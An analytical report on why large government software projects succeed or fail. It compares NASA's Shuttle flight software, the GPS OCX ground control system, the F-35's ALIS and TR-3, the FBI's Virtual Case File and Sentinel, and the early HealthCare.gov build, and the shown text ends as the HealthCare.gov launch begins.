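NASA and its contractors made more than 2,000 changes to the Shuttle software's requirements between 1975 and the first flight in 1981, and IBM delivered the software in a series of working releases, each adding to the last. The method is therefore difficult to classify as either requirements-first or iterative. NASA insisted on a precise written agreement before anyone changed the code, but like the SAGE team, it could learn from a working version before writing the next agreement.

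### How the team dealt with errors

When anyone found an error, IBM's procedure required the team to remove it, identify its cause, correct the weakness in the process that had let it through, and search the rest of the program for similar errors. In one case, a rounding mistake caused an astronaut's training program to freeze as the Shuttle's robot arm approached a full rotation. The programmers found eight other places where the same mistake might matter. Seven were harmless, but the eighth could have turned the main antenna away from the ground at a critical moment.

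Managers blamed the process for an error and did not punish the programmer, which gave programmers less reason to hide mistakes. One team wrote the code and another looked for faults in it, and the two reported to different managers. By 1996 the group was finding 85 per cent of errors before formal testing began. After delivery, NASA spent another six to nine months testing each release with the flight hardware and training crews on it.

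These teams still worked for the same company. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a National Research Council committee objected that IBM was doing the supposedly independent checks on its own software. In 1988 NASA gave the job to a separate firm, Intermetrics, whose staff examined the most critical code and proposed corrections.

NASA was proud of its software, but once things seemed to be going well, it tried to save money by cutting a safeguard, the Intermetrics team that checked the code. It had reduced the team from 40 people to 24, at a cost of $3.2 million a year, and planned to abolish it by October 1992. The 1993 review opposed this, partly because NASA had changed 60,000 lines in its two latest updates, and NASA relented. Intermetrics still reported to the Shuttle programme office, although earlier reviews had wanted the checkers outside its control.

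### The error record

Fishman called the program "bug-free" and as perfect as human beings had achieved. The last three versions had one error each, and the last 11 had a total of 17. He claimed that commercial programs of similar complexity would have had 5,000 errors, but gave no source for the figure.

Orr, who worked on the software for many years, gives a less flattering account in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015). Orr counted 2,764 errors in the releases before the first flight and estimated that about 55 of them could have destroyed the Shuttle. More than 300 undiscovered errors remained when Challenger was lost. Fishman's figures can also be accurate, since they describe later versions and can include only errors found by 1996.

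Some of the errors were dangerous. In September 1981 a crew was practising an emergency landing in Spain when all four primary computers froze. The backup took over. The first Shuttle crew had flown with the same fault five months earlier. In August 1984, hours before a launch, a test showed that a timing fault could disrupt the commands that released the boosters and fuel tank. Orr puts the chance of this happening at one in six. NASA postponed the launch to correct the fault. In 1986 IBM's testers found a fault in the emergency procedures that had been aboard 24 missions. It would have mattered only after a rare combination of engine failures, but the backup could not then have saved the crew.

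Two Shuttles were lost to hardware failures and none to software errors. NASA estimated in hindsight that the first flight had a 1 in 12 chance of losing the vehicle and crew, and a 1 in 600 chance of losing them to a software error during ascent. Near the end of the programme the figures were 1 in 90 and 1 in 4,400. In both cases software contributed about 2 per cent of the risk. These estimates depend on a model, because 135 flights are far too few to measure such small risks directly, but they are strong evidence against the idea that software was the part NASA couldn't manage.

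### What the two projects had in common

In each case one organisation operated the system and could settle disputes about what it should do. As with Apollo's guidance software, the users were trained staff and much of the specification came from physics. The team could therefore simulate an aircraft's path or a spacecraft's descent and compare the program's answer with a calculation made another way. People still had to decide the rest of the specification, such as how an operator should direct a fighter or what a crew should do when an engine failed.

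The people who knew the software also stayed with it. SDC kept the methods of Lincoln Laboratory for more than 15 years, and one member of the Shuttle group had worked on its software for 22 years. Such a team is vulnerable to events outside the project. IBM sold the Shuttle group in 1994, and by 1996 it belonged to Lockheed Martin. *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* (Orr, 2010), a NASA talk, identifies 1993 to 1998, when aerospace companies were merging, as the worst period for morale and staff turnover.

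Administrative software rarely has these advantages together. Several agencies may share responsibility for a benefit, and millions of untrained people apply for it. Eligibility depends on law rather than physics, so when two rules conflict, the programmers must wait for an official or a court to interpret them. Legislators may want a new payment within months, whereas a Shuttle software update took up to 28 months. NASA could postpone a flight until the software was ready, but people who have lost their jobs need the money on time.

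Both projects also had generous budgets, because the Air Force feared nuclear attack and NASA could lose a crew. In 1956 Benington's paper put the cost of an instruction at more than $50, which dismayed the programmers who heard it, most of whom hoped to bring the cost below $1. Forty years later the Shuttle group employed 260 people at $35 million a year, or about $135,000 a person and $83 for each line of the program. This made it one of the country's most expensive software organisations for its output.

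The 1993 review put the annual cost of the Shuttle's flight software at well over $100 million, including about $60 million for the development contractors and $24 million for a test laboratory. Judging by the updates of 1990 and 1991, the contractors changed roughly 30,000 lines a year. That comes to about $2,000 per line changed, though the $60 million also covered maintaining the rest of the code.

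Few public projects could pay this much for reliability. Fishman argued that the group's most important habits, such as planning before coding and keeping full records, were cheap and already standard in other kinds of engineering, which is hard to accept when one modest change needed 2,500 pages of specification. But most public projects don't need software this reliable. A wrong benefit payment can do serious harm, but the agency can usually correct it, so checking every line of a payments system as thoroughly as the Shuttle's software would be wasteful. SAGE is the more encouraging precedent on cost, since many of its programmers were beginners and Benington thought a more gradual approach would have halved the bill.

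Money also did not guarantee a result like NASA's. Fishman noted that in the same years the tax service and the National Weather Service had projects running years late and hundreds of millions of dollars over budget, enough to pay for the Shuttle software group several times over.

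## GPS and the F-35: hardware delivered before its software

To modernise GPS, the US Air Force ordered new satellites from Lockheed Martin in 2008 and new control software from Raytheon in 2010. The satellites were years late, but they work. The Space Force, which had taken over GPS, accepted the software in July 2025, more than nine years late. The Pentagon cancelled it nine months later. The F-35 fighter is a less clear case, because some of its hardware was also late, and its hardware and software faults are harder to separate.

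### How GPS works

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver uses signals from at least four satellites to work out its distance from each one, and from those distances its own position. The satellites' clocks must be extremely accurate, because an error of a millionth of a second puts the measured distance out by about 300 metres.

The ground control system keeps the satellites accurate. Seventeen monitoring stations around the world receive the signals, and a master control station in Colorado calculates each satellite's orbit and clock error. Four antennas then send corrections to the satellites. Most of this ground system is software, and a satellite with a new signal is of limited use until the software can command and check that signal.

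In 2000 the Pentagon began to modernise all three parts of GPS. It planned a new generation of satellites, GPS III, and new military receivers for M-code, an encrypted signal that is harder to jam. A new ground system, the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX), was to run the satellites and make the new signals usable.

### A contract signed early

The Air Force first paid Raytheon and Northrop Grumman about $160 million each to build competing prototypes of OCX, according to *GPS* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In February 2010 the Air Force gave Raytheon an $886 million development contract, with the work due by March 2016. The usual figure for the whole programme's original cost, including the government's own expenses, is $3.7 billion.

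The Air Force signed the contract with Raytheon before holding a preliminary design review, where engineers check that a design is sound enough to develop in detail. It believed the prototypes had removed much of the risk, and it did not want to pay two companies until the review. The satellite contract had also been signed 21 months earlier. The Air Force did not produce a detailed cost estimate until November 2012. The estimate for development alone was $1.6 billion, and officials then formally recognised for the first time how far Raytheon had underbid.

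Cybersecurity accounted for much of the gap. The security rules were in the requirements from the start, but Raytheon and the Air Force read them differently for three years. Earlier military programmes had routinely obtained waivers from some of the rules, and Raytheon expected the same, but the Air Force waived none of them for GPS. Raytheon officials told GAO that they had not understood how much the rules would require until as late as 2013. By then the company had built in open-source code without making sure it complied, and had to rework it. Raytheon objected that the contract did not say how thoroughly it had to scan such code.

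Other requirements kept changing. The design review eventually took place in August 2011, and Raytheon estimated that nearly two-thirds of the requirements in force at that point had changed by mid-2012. The M-code specification was only a draft when the company signed the contract, and the Air Force was still making significant changes to it in 2014.

### Coding before the engineering was done

Raytheon divided the work into eight iterations, each adding code to the last, instead of using requirements-first development, the method that critics usually blame for failures of this kind. Engineers still had to decide what each iteration would do and how the parts would connect. By the design review, Raytheon had completed only two iterations and had outlined the requirements for the other six at a high level. The Air Force narrowed the review to the two completed iterations.

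OCX programmers often put off difficult jobs to later iterations, so the hardest work piled up. They also had to redo code they had written before the engineering was complete. None of the early iterations ran a real satellite, so the team worked in short cycles without the daily use that normally reveals mistakes.

The satellite schedule made this worse. In 2011 the Air Force expected to launch the first GPS III satellite in May 2014, before OCX would be ready, so the Pentagon told the Air Force to split off the launch functions as a separate release, called block 0. Raytheon had to reorganise its plan two years into the work. The satellite did not launch until December 2018, more than four years later than expected.

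Block 0 was one of the few parts of OCX that worked in practice. Raytheon delivered it in 2017, and controllers used it to launch and test the first GPS III satellite, but it could not operate satellites in the working constellation. That required blocks 1 and 2, which the Air Force had planned to take separately but later combined into a single delivery, so more could go wrong at once.

### Forecasts

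Outside review teams chartered by the Pentagon began warning about OCX in 2011. Their forecasts for block 1, the first release able to run the constellation, were consistently later than the Air Force's.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected delivery of block 1 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | Contract | August 2015 |
| October 2011 | Independent reviewers | November 2016 to March 2017 |
| July 2012 | Air Force | February to October 2016 |
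| March 2013 | Independent reviewers | February to July 2018 |
| September 2013 | Air Force | December 2016 |
| October 2014 | Independent reviewers | November 2020 |
| December 2014 | Air Force | July 2019 |

The Air Force could ignore the reviewers, because their findings were only advice. In September 2013 it told the Pentagon's acquisition chief that block 1 would be two months late. That November it ordered Raytheon to stop development and finish the engineering. In 2014 the Pentagon's test office called the Air Force's GPS schedules "inaccurate, implausible, and incoherent".

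The outside reviewers had less reason than officials to be optimistic, but they were also wrong by years. Raytheon delivered block 1, combined with block 2, in 2025. The reviewers probably erred because nobody could see how much work remained. Raytheon was finding defects faster than it could fix them, and most came to light late in development. Some defects arose because the Air Force, to save money on hardware, had asked for several differently configured computing environments, and software that ran on one often needed rework before it would run on another.

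By 2016 costs had risen so far that the law required the Pentagon either to end the programme or to certify to Congress that it should continue, and the Pentagon chose to continue. A Pentagon inquiry, summarised in GAO's *Global Positioning System* (2019), blamed an unrealistic schedule, the underestimated cost of cybersecurity, and poor performance by both Raytheon and the government. The government performed poorly because it lacked software expertise. NASA had engineers who could challenge its contractors on Apollo and the Shuttle, but the Air Force discovered only through an audit in August 2012 that Raytheon was not following its own rules for secure code.

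The Pentagon then brought in its Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists, which persuaded it to have Raytheon test and combine code continuously and automate much of the process. By 2018, building and testing a version of the software took less than seven hours on average, down from four weeks or more. But the faster builds did not make up for six years of earlier decisions, and Raytheon was still taking five months to do every four months of planned work. The new method was itself behind schedule, and repairing defects took longer than the schedule assumed.

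### Accepted, then cancelled

The Space Force formally accepted OCX in July 2025 after several years of factory tests, although some problems found in those tests remained unresolved. It then tested the system with the real satellites, ground equipment and receivers. According to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026), these later tests revealed problems in many areas that would have put existing military and civilian services at risk. The Pentagon cancelled OCX on 17 April 2026.

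The government took delivery of OCX before it knew whether the system could run GPS. Raytheon's parent company, RTX, could therefore tell Air & Space Forces Magazine shortly before the cancellation that it had delivered "a mission-capable system". The magazine's *Pentagon Eyes Canceling ‘Troubled’ GPS Ground System* reports that Thomas Ainsworth, the acting head of space acquisition, blamed management and engineering failures by both the government and the company.

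The Space Force put the cost at about $6.27 billion by January 2026, including its own testing and support. That is roughly 70 per cent above the original $3.7 billion, for a system that never entered full service. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) gives more than $7 billion, possibly because the two bodies counted different activities. The estimate for finishing the system had reached nearly $8 billion.

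The decision to cancel OCX came late and quite suddenly. Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges* reported that budget documents released the same month still included about $332 million for OCX in the next financial year.

### Satellites without their control system

The GPS III satellites also had serious problems. A fault in the navigation payload alone delayed them by two years, according to Inside GNSS's *GAO*, a trade-press account of a 2016 audit. The auditors still considered the satellites' dependence on OCX the greater obstacle to modernising GPS. Other military satellites did much worse. The cost of SBIRS, a missile-warning system, grew by nearly 300 per cent, and its launch slipped by about nine years.

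Once Lockheed had solved the early faults, production went well. All ten GPS III satellites were ready for launch by December 2022, according to *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). The last one reached orbit on 21 April 2026, four days after the Pentagon cancelled the system meant to control it.

The satellites provide ordinary GPS signals, but some of their new functions are idle or only partly available. One is L5, a civilian signal intended partly for aviation. The Vanguard USA's *SDA Tranche 1 launch targets Oct. 10 as GPS moves off OCX* reports that 21 satellites carry it, including all ten GPS IIIs, but the ground system still cannot monitor it. Without checks for errors, airlines can hardly rely on the signal.

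OCX caused only part of the delay to M-code. The Air Force launched the first satellite able to broadcast it in 2005, but GAO found nearly two decades later that delays to both the ground system and the receivers were preventing wide use. The receivers are hardware, but software delayed them too. An early receiver programme spent about $498 million over seven years and produced only prototypes, partly because its managers had underestimated how complex the software would be. Even if OCX had been fully working in 2016, few military receivers would have been ready to use M-code.

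### Upgrading the older system

GPS kept working throughout because the Air Force continued to run the system that OCX was meant to replace. That system, the Architecture Evolution Plan, entered service in 2007, and Lockheed maintains it. In 2015 GAO wrote that it could not support GPS III satellites. The following year, with OCX delayed again, the Air Force began paying Lockheed to modify it so that it could.

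One upgrade lets the older control system operate GPS III satellites, though only with the functions of earlier models. Another provides the core functions of M-code. Both were supposed to be stopgaps until OCX arrived, but they became the basis of the new plan. The Space Force cited a decade of successful upgrades as a reason to expect further ones to succeed.

Benington later wished the SAGE team had extended a working system. The GPS controllers already know how their current system behaves, and if one change fails they still have the previous version. OCX had to reproduce everything the old system did, add new functions and meet much stricter security rules before it could take over.

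Still, the upgrades look better beside OCX partly because Lockheed had a smaller job. Its upgrades did not provide full M-code or the new civilian signals, which were much of the reason for buying OCX. The older system also lacked modern cybersecurity protections when GAO examined the programme in 2019. The test office assessed its defences in 2025 but planned to publish the results only in a classified report, so outsiders cannot tell how far the upgrades have closed the gap. Inside GNSS's *Space Force Terminates GPS Next Generation Ground Control Program After $6.27 Billion* points out that GPS now depends on a control system designed before the GPS III satellites.

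In 2010, nobody had yet shown that the old system could control GPS III, and its weak security was a good reason to start again. As late as March 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Upgrading Current GPS Ground System “Now a Viable Option”*, a Space Force official described further upgrades as "now a viable option", which suggests that the service had not always thought so. The original decision to replace the old system was defensible, but it is harder to defend continuing to fund the replacement as one large delivery after the old system was flying the new satellites. By then the Air Force had a working alternative and a long record of missed forecasts.

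The upgrades will face a harder test with GPS IIIF, a further generation of satellites that is due to start launching in 2028 and needs new control functions. The Space Force gave Lockheed a task order worth up to $105 million to support the satellites' launch and testing. Jamison's *Lockheed Martin Secures $105M Task Order for GPS IIIF Launch Support* describes it as a fixed-price order. A company can accept a fixed price more easily when it already maintains the system it has to change. The Vanguard USA reports another $199 million in awards since April, but none of the recent contracts covers L5. It also cites a GAO warning that the ground system must be ready by early 2027 to support a launch in 2028.

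Raytheon was meant to do this work through a follow-on version called OCX 3F, which builds directly on the OCX software. The test office had said that OCX 3F depended on OCX entering service. RTX was still under contract for OCX 3F just after OCX was cancelled, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System Contract*. But the cancellation removed the system that OCX 3F was meant to build on, and Lockheed is now preparing the older system to support GPS IIIF, which was the main purpose of OCX 3F.

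### The F-35

The F-35 had problems with its hardware as well as its software. According to GAO, the Pentagon finished the aircraft's original development programme in March 2024, more than a decade late and $250 billion over the planned cost. By then it had been flying the aircraft for years.

The F-35's logistics software, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), resembles the administrative systems that governments often struggle with. ALIS tracks parts, schedules maintenance and helps crews plan missions. Lockheed, which builds the aircraft, also developed ALIS. Squadrons found that its electronic records for parts were often missing or wrong, and a bad record could keep a safe aircraft on the ground by making the system list it as unfit to fly. Maintenance crews spent many hours correcting entries and keeping separate records by hand.

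In January 2020 the Pentagon announced that it would replace ALIS with a new system, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), by the end of 2022, but it missed that date. The programme first sent out smaller, faster computers that ran the existing ALIS software, and then planned to turn ALIS into ODIN in stages. As with GPS, the plan changed from replacing the old system to upgrading it gradually, although here the new computers arrived before the new software.

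Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) shows how closely hardware and software can depend on each other. The upgrade gives the F-35 a new central processor, more memory and a new cockpit display, which later weapons and sensors will need. Suppliers had trouble designing and producing some of the parts, so the software team had too little finished equipment to test on. The software was also unstable, and pilots sometimes had to restart systems in flight. From July 2023 the Pentagon refused to accept new aircraft with TR-3, and Lockheed parked them. Deliveries resumed a year later with interim software that was good enough for training but not for combat.

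Unfinished software kept completed aircraft on the ground, which is why people often describe this as a software delay, but part of that software was late because of the hardware. A table that assigned the lost year to only one of them would be misleading.

The government's incentives also did little to help. GAO found that the F-35 programme had paid contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery, under terms that let them deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still collect part of the fee. These fees were for delivering whole aircraft, so they give no reason to think the Pentagon was stricter with hardware.

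### Where faults in the whole system appear

TR-3 points to a limit in both comparisons. Control software has to work with every other part of a system, so mistakes made elsewhere often show up in it. Raytheon had to alter OCX when the Air Force changed the M-code specification, and had to reorganise its plan when a satellite's launch date moved. The government could count a satellite as delivered before anyone had used all its signals, but OCX had to run several generations of satellites together, through ground stations and equipment that other organisations had built. Some of the cost recorded against OCX was the cost of making GPS work as one system.

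This does not excuse most of what went wrong. Raytheon used code it had not checked and reviewed its own programmers' work poorly, and the satellites caused neither failure. Lockheed managed to adapt the older control system, which also had to work with GPS III. But Lockheed could first make the new satellites behave like old ones and leave the harder functions for later.

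## The FBI's case file system: one agency, three ways of building

Between 2001 and 2012 the FBI tried three times to replace its paper case files with an electronic system. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a defence contractor, wrote the Virtual Case File, which the FBI abandoned in 2005. Lockheed Martin then delivered the first two of four planned phases of a successor called Sentinel (unrelated to the missile of the same name). In 2010 the FBI took over Sentinel and finished it with a team of about 40. The agency and the task stayed much the same throughout, but the FBI changed several other things when it changed who built the system, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that small in-house teams beat contractors.

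### A modest job that grew

In the 1990s, FBI agents recorded each step of an investigation on a standard form, which a supervisor signed and a clerk entered into the Automated Case Support (ACS) system. The signed paper remained the official record. ACS dated from 1995 but had no icons or mouse support, and staff had to go through 12 screens to upload one document, so some avoided using it.

In November 2000 Congress provided $379.8 million over three years for an upgrade programme, which the FBI named Trilogy. The Department of Justice (DOJ), which oversees the FBI, thought the work was too large for one company, so the FBI hired DynCorp to supply computers and networks and SAIC to improve the software. SAIC's original task was to give ACS and four other programs a web interface, so that agents could point and click.

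After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it emerged that separate FBI offices had held clues nobody had put together. The FBI stopped work on the interface that December and asked SAIC for a completely new system to handle forms, approvals, evidence and searches. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of Virtual Case File* (2005), SAIC had won the contract based on its plan for the interface, and some officials later thought the FBI should have held a new competition. A new competition would have taken time, and the FBI was trying to go faster.

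Agents and SAIC engineers spent six months of 2002 working out what the system should do. The resulting document ran to more than 800 pages, and a project engineer told IEEE Spectrum magazine (Goldstein 2005) that it even specified where buttons went on the screen. SAIC promised a first version by December 2003, six months earlier than originally planned. To meet that date, it had eight teams write different parts at once, and later struggled to combine the parts. The FBI meant to switch all staff from ACS to the new system in a single weekend, between Friday and Monday, with no way back if it failed.

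SAIC's programmers worked in cycles, writing a block of code, showing it to agents and revising it, although the project looks like requirements-first development and *How the FBI blew $1 billion on an efficiency project* (Lerner, 2026) describes it that way. The agents requested about 400 changes in a year, ranging from moving a button to changes that affected the work of all eight teams. SAIC had priced the job assuming that the requirements would barely change, so each request could start an argument about whether the contract covered it.

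### Nobody to judge the work

The DOJ initially required the FBI to act as its own systems integrator, although nobody at the bureau had enough experience. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005) found that 15 people had held key IT posts in a little over three years, including five permanent or acting chief information officers. The agent the FBI put in charge of the Virtual Case File had never managed an IT project.

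The FBI had not written an acceptance test either. One official told the House investigators that its attitude was "I'll know it when I see it." When SAIC delivered the first version in December 2003, the FBI rejected it, and the government's contracting office sent SAIC a list of 17 faults. SAIC replied that some of these were new requests. The contracting office then divided the list into 65 issues and ruled that 20 were changes to the requirements and that SAIC was responsible for fixing the rest. In a separate review, the FBI found about 400 problems but did not tell SAIC about them.

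Outside engineers found 37 basic design flaws. One server sat directly beneath the machine it backed up, so a single spill could have disabled both. The engineers thought the FBI should have had enough expertise to act as an "educated consumer" and direct more of the technical work.

Contractors advising the FBI told the Inspector General that weak management had harmed the Virtual Case File more than the terms of its cost-plus contract had. They seem to be right, because a fixed price would not have stopped the FBI from changing its mind. Some FBI managers blamed the contract, which obliged SAIC only to make its best effort, and wanted fixed prices in future. But the FBI did not know what it wanted when it signed, and one official doubted that any company would have bid for the project at a fixed price.

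SAIC asked for another $56.5 million to finish the first version, and the FBI cancelled the project in March 2005. The $170 million usually given as the loss was the budget for the whole software component. The FBI spent about $105 million of it on the Virtual Case File itself, $40 million on equipment, much of which it expected to reuse, and $17 million on a final trial. About $7 million was unspent.

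In that trial, SAIC delivered one small part of the system, which let agents submit documents for approval electronically. The House investigators called the delivery a complete success and credited clear requirements, sensible milestones and close attention from senior managers. They also reported that the trial failed to meet users' needs, which contributed to the cancellation. SAIC could evidently meet a specification when the FBI managed the contractor properly, but the specification did not describe a system that agents would find useful.

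### Trilogy's hardware

DynCorp's half of Trilogy lets us compare hardware and software directly within one programme. According to the Inspector General, the budget for computers and networks rose from $238.6 million to $337.0 million (41 per cent), and the software budget rose from $119.2 million to $170.0 million (43 per cent). The House investigators used lower original estimates, but they also found that the two budgets' percentage increases were within a few points of each other.

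Congress had paid extra to have the equipment installed by July 2002. DynCorp and the company that absorbed it finished in April 2004, 22 months after the accelerated deadline and just before the original one. DynCorp had no detailed schedule until an FBI manager demanded one in April 2002. The delays also affected SAIC, because the FBI could not test some of SAIC's software without the new equipment.

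The FBI did not manage the hardware much better than the software, but it still got computers that worked. It was buying ordinary desktop machines, printers and networking equipment, which other organisations already used and which it could inspect on delivery. This supports the idea that a well-defined task can succeed despite poor management, but it is weak evidence of whether the FBI could have built an unfamiliar machine.

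### Sentinel under Lockheed Martin

After the Virtual Case File failed, the Inspector General advised the FBI to freeze the critical requirements before signing another contract, to set milestones and to penalise missed ones. The FBI introduced much stricter management for the successor system, Sentinel. In March 2006 it gave Lockheed Martin a $305 million contract within a $425 million project, to run until December 2009. Each of the four phases was supposed to give staff something usable.

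Lockheed completed the first phase in June 2007. It consisted mainly of a web portal to ACS and pages summarising each agent's cases. The portal was close to what the FBI had first hired SAIC to build in 2001. By Lerner's account, this phase alone generated more than 20,000 pages of documentation.

The FBI and Lockheed then divided the remaining work into smaller pieces, so that users would get something new every three to six months. They raised the budget to $451 million and moved the completion date to June 2010, and later to September. In December 2009 Lockheed delivered part of the second phase with only three of the eight electronic forms it should have included. Agents who tested the software were overwhelmingly negative, and it sometimes deleted hours of their work. The FBI accepted it on condition that Lockheed fix the problems, and waited until July 2010 to give it to the rest of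 the staff.

By August 2010 the FBI had spent about $405 million and had received two of the system's four phases. Nextgov's *Inspector general slams FBI IT program; bureau officials defend it* (2010) reported the Inspector General's view that the hardest work remained and the FBI's objection that he had misrepresented its management. But the FBI had already told Lockheed to stop work on the last two phases. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had estimated that finishing would take another six years and $351 million.

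Lerner (2026), in *Sentinel, or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk*, counts at least 18 government bodies that oversaw the two systems, most of them staffed by people with no background in software. He argues that these bodies pushed the FBI towards more paperwork. In November 2009, though, the Inspector General also recommended putting a federally employed engineer on the project and involving users more.

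### Finishing Sentinel in-house

While Lockheed was struggling, some technically skilled FBI staff unofficially built a working prototype of a case management system, which they called Lavender. They showed it to senior managers, including a chief information officer and a chief technology officer recently hired from the private sector. In September 2010 the FBI announced that it would finish Sentinel itself.

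The new team had about 40 people, fewer than half of whom wrote software. The FBI cut Lockheed's staff on the project from about 135 to 10. The team worked in two-week cycles and showed executives the results after each one. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of the Sentinel Project* (2011) gives the budget as $32.6 million, although The Washington Times (2010) had reported an FBI estimate of $20 million.

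The plan was to finish the software in September 2011, but the date soon slipped, and the plan for releasing it changed as well.

| Date of plan | Planned release to all users |
|---|---|
| October 2010 | Four quarterly releases, the last by October 2011 |
| Spring 2011 | Two releases, in September and November 2011 |
| August 2011 | One release, in January 2012 |
| December 2011 | One release, in May 2012 |

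The FBI launched the system on 1 July 2012. Lerner writes that the team regularly released working software to users across the agency, but this is hard to reconcile with the Inspector General's account, in which a single launch replaced the quarterly releases. The single launch was closer to SAIC's plan than to the ideal of iterative development.

But the FBI first held an exercise in October 2011, in which 743 people from across the agency used Sentinel as their case system. Sentinel went down twice, and the FBI concluded that its computers did not have enough capacity. Buying more delayed the launch by months, but the FBI had found the problem before everyone depended on the system. SAIC's plan to switch systems over a weekend had left no time to find such a problem first.

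The team was behind schedule but under budget. By August 2011 it had used 88 per cent of its original schedule and 35 per cent of its budget to develop half of the planned functions. Even the figure of half was uncertain, because the FBI had kept no record of whether finished pieces met its own criteria, and the Inspector General found that staff had marked some as complete before testing ended. An FBI official said that the team later retested everything as part of the whole system.

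The FBI also restricted what its independent checkers could see. Its chief technology officer argued that wider access would interfere with the programmers' two-week cycles. This was less risky for the FBI than it would have been for NASA with the Shuttle, but the team's success does not show that the checks were unnecessary.

### How much of the success was the team's

Lerner attributes the recovery above all to the FBI's own technical staff. He calculates that the FBI had previously spent $884 million in today's money on unusable software, and contrasts this with an in-house budget of about $20 million. This contrast is too sharp, because staff across the FBI had been using Lockheed's first phase of Sentinel since 2007, and the $405 million spent on the system by 2010 included some of the cost of running it.

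The in-house figure also excludes some costs. The FBI planned to pay for the extra computers from Sentinel's operating funds. The $451 million budget had originally included two years of operation after completion, but the delays used up that allowance. InformationWeek's *FBI Sentinel Case Management System Actually Over Budget* put further costs at $60 million over two years, much of it for contractors who would maintain and improve the system. It also reported that the FBI had kept some old systems and data in place, although it had originally planned to move everything out of ACS and retire it.

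The in-house team started with several advantages that SAIC had lacked. Trilogy's computers and network were already in place. SAIC had to design a replacement while the FBI was still deciding what it wanted. By the time the in-house team took over, the FBI had requirements for a successor, based partly on its work with SAIC in 2002, and had since seen agents reject two versions of the software. Agents could also use Lockheed's first two phases while they waited.

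Even so, the team probably finished sooner than Lockheed would have. Lockheed had offered to complete Sentinel in three years for $194 million, according to Lerner, and the FBI took about 21 months. The three years was only a forecast, but Lockheed's earlier forecasts had all been too optimistic, so there is little reason to think it would have finished early.

It is much harder to say why the team was faster. The FBI changed the builder, the size of the team, the method and the senior managers at about the same time. It never tried a small contractor team working in short cycles under the new managers, which would have isolated the effect of using its own employees. Short cycles alone are an unlikely explanation, because SAIC showed agents its code as it went along and Lockheed split its work into increments, as Raytheon did on the GPS control system. Contractors are not always the problem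 either, since Lockheed successfully upgraded the older GPS system.

Working in-house may have helped the FBI because it could change its plans without renegotiating a contract. With SAIC, each change raised the question of who should pay, and the two sides eventually needed an arbitrator. The FBI's own team could move on to other work, much as Los Alamos did when it dropped the plutonium gun. The FBI might have got some of this flexibility from a contract that paid for a team's time, but only if it had managers who knew what to ask the team to do next.

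An agency needs staff who can judge how big a software job is, even if it then hires a company to do the work. The FBI lacked such staff when it hired SAIC. In 2010 Lavender gave the FBI's executives independent evidence that the job might be much smaller than Lockheed and MITRE thought.

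## HealthCare.gov and Universal Credit: failed starts and recoveries

The FBI could test its new case system with its own staff before everyone depended on it. HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website, and Universal Credit, a British welfare payment, had to serve millions of untrained people under rules that officials were still writing. Both systems failed at first but eventually worked. HealthCare.gov took two months to repair after its launch in October 2013. The British government restarted Universal Credit in February 2013 and was still moving the last claimants onto it in 2026.

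### What HealthCare.gov had to do

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required every state to have a marketplace where people could compare private health insurance plans and apply for help with the cost. The federal government had to run one for any state that did not build its own. Leaders at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) at first expected as few as eight states might need a federal marketplace, but 36 did. In January 2011 HHS gave the project to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), its agency that ran the existing public health insurance programmes.

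HealthCare.gov had to determine what each applicant qualified for while the applicant waited. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) describes a data hub that checked the applicant's Social Security number with the Social Security Administration, citizenship or immigration status with the Department of Homeland Security, and income against tax records. The hub also had to check whether the applicant already had cover through the military or a state's Medicaid programme, which would rule out a subsidy. The site then displayed the available plans and sent the applicant's choice to an insurer.

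HHS had already built a much simpler site that only described insurance plans. A small team finished it in three months in 2010 for about $17 million, and it ran smoothly. Staff later told the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) that this success may have led them to underestimate the full version.

### Many contracts and no integrator

CMS divided the work among 62 contracts and task orders, to which it had committed $840 million by March 2014. In September 2011 it hired CGI Federal to build the core marketplace system and QSSI to build the data hub, both on cost-plus contracts. GAO thought cost-plus contracts may have been reasonable when so much was undecided, but that they called for close supervision. CMS had required a plan for checking the quality of CGI's work, but its officials were unsure whether they had ever received one. Staff found a copy in June 2014, and nobody could recall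 using it.

An adviser recommended hiring a systems integrator. CMS's technical leaders believed the agency was already doing that job, although few of its staff had experience integrating anything so large. When investigators asked who had led the project, staff named four different divisions and several posts that nobody held.

Policy decisions also came late. CMS did not know until early 2013 which states would use the federal site, and work on the regulations slowed while the Supreme Court considered whether the law was constitutional. CMS did not settle some rules on benefits and Medicaid applications until February and June 2013. CGI was using iterative development, which can cope with changing requirements, but CMS often changed them in the middle of a two-week cycle. The programmers therefore couldn't finish and test one piece before starting the next.

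CMS also instructed CGI to use an unfamiliar type of database, despite the company's warnings that it lacked the expertise. QSSI used the same database for the hub without reporting the same problems, because it hired enough specialists. GAO also found that CMS had built a prototype of the hub and could give QSSI a clear technical framework, but could not do this for the marketplace system. The two companies worked for the same agency under the same type of contract, so neither the agency nor the contract type can explain why CGI had more trouble. QSSI also built the account system that failed on launch day, so the difference was not simply that QSSI was the better company.

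### The launch

Between July 2011 and July 2013, CMS received 18 detailed written warnings about the project. In July 2013 CGI missed the deadline for a fairly simple feature that let people create accounts in advance, and CMS found 105 defects in it. CMS then increased its own staff on the project from 51 to 111, with two months left. It also postponed the Spanish-language site and a tool for browsing plans.

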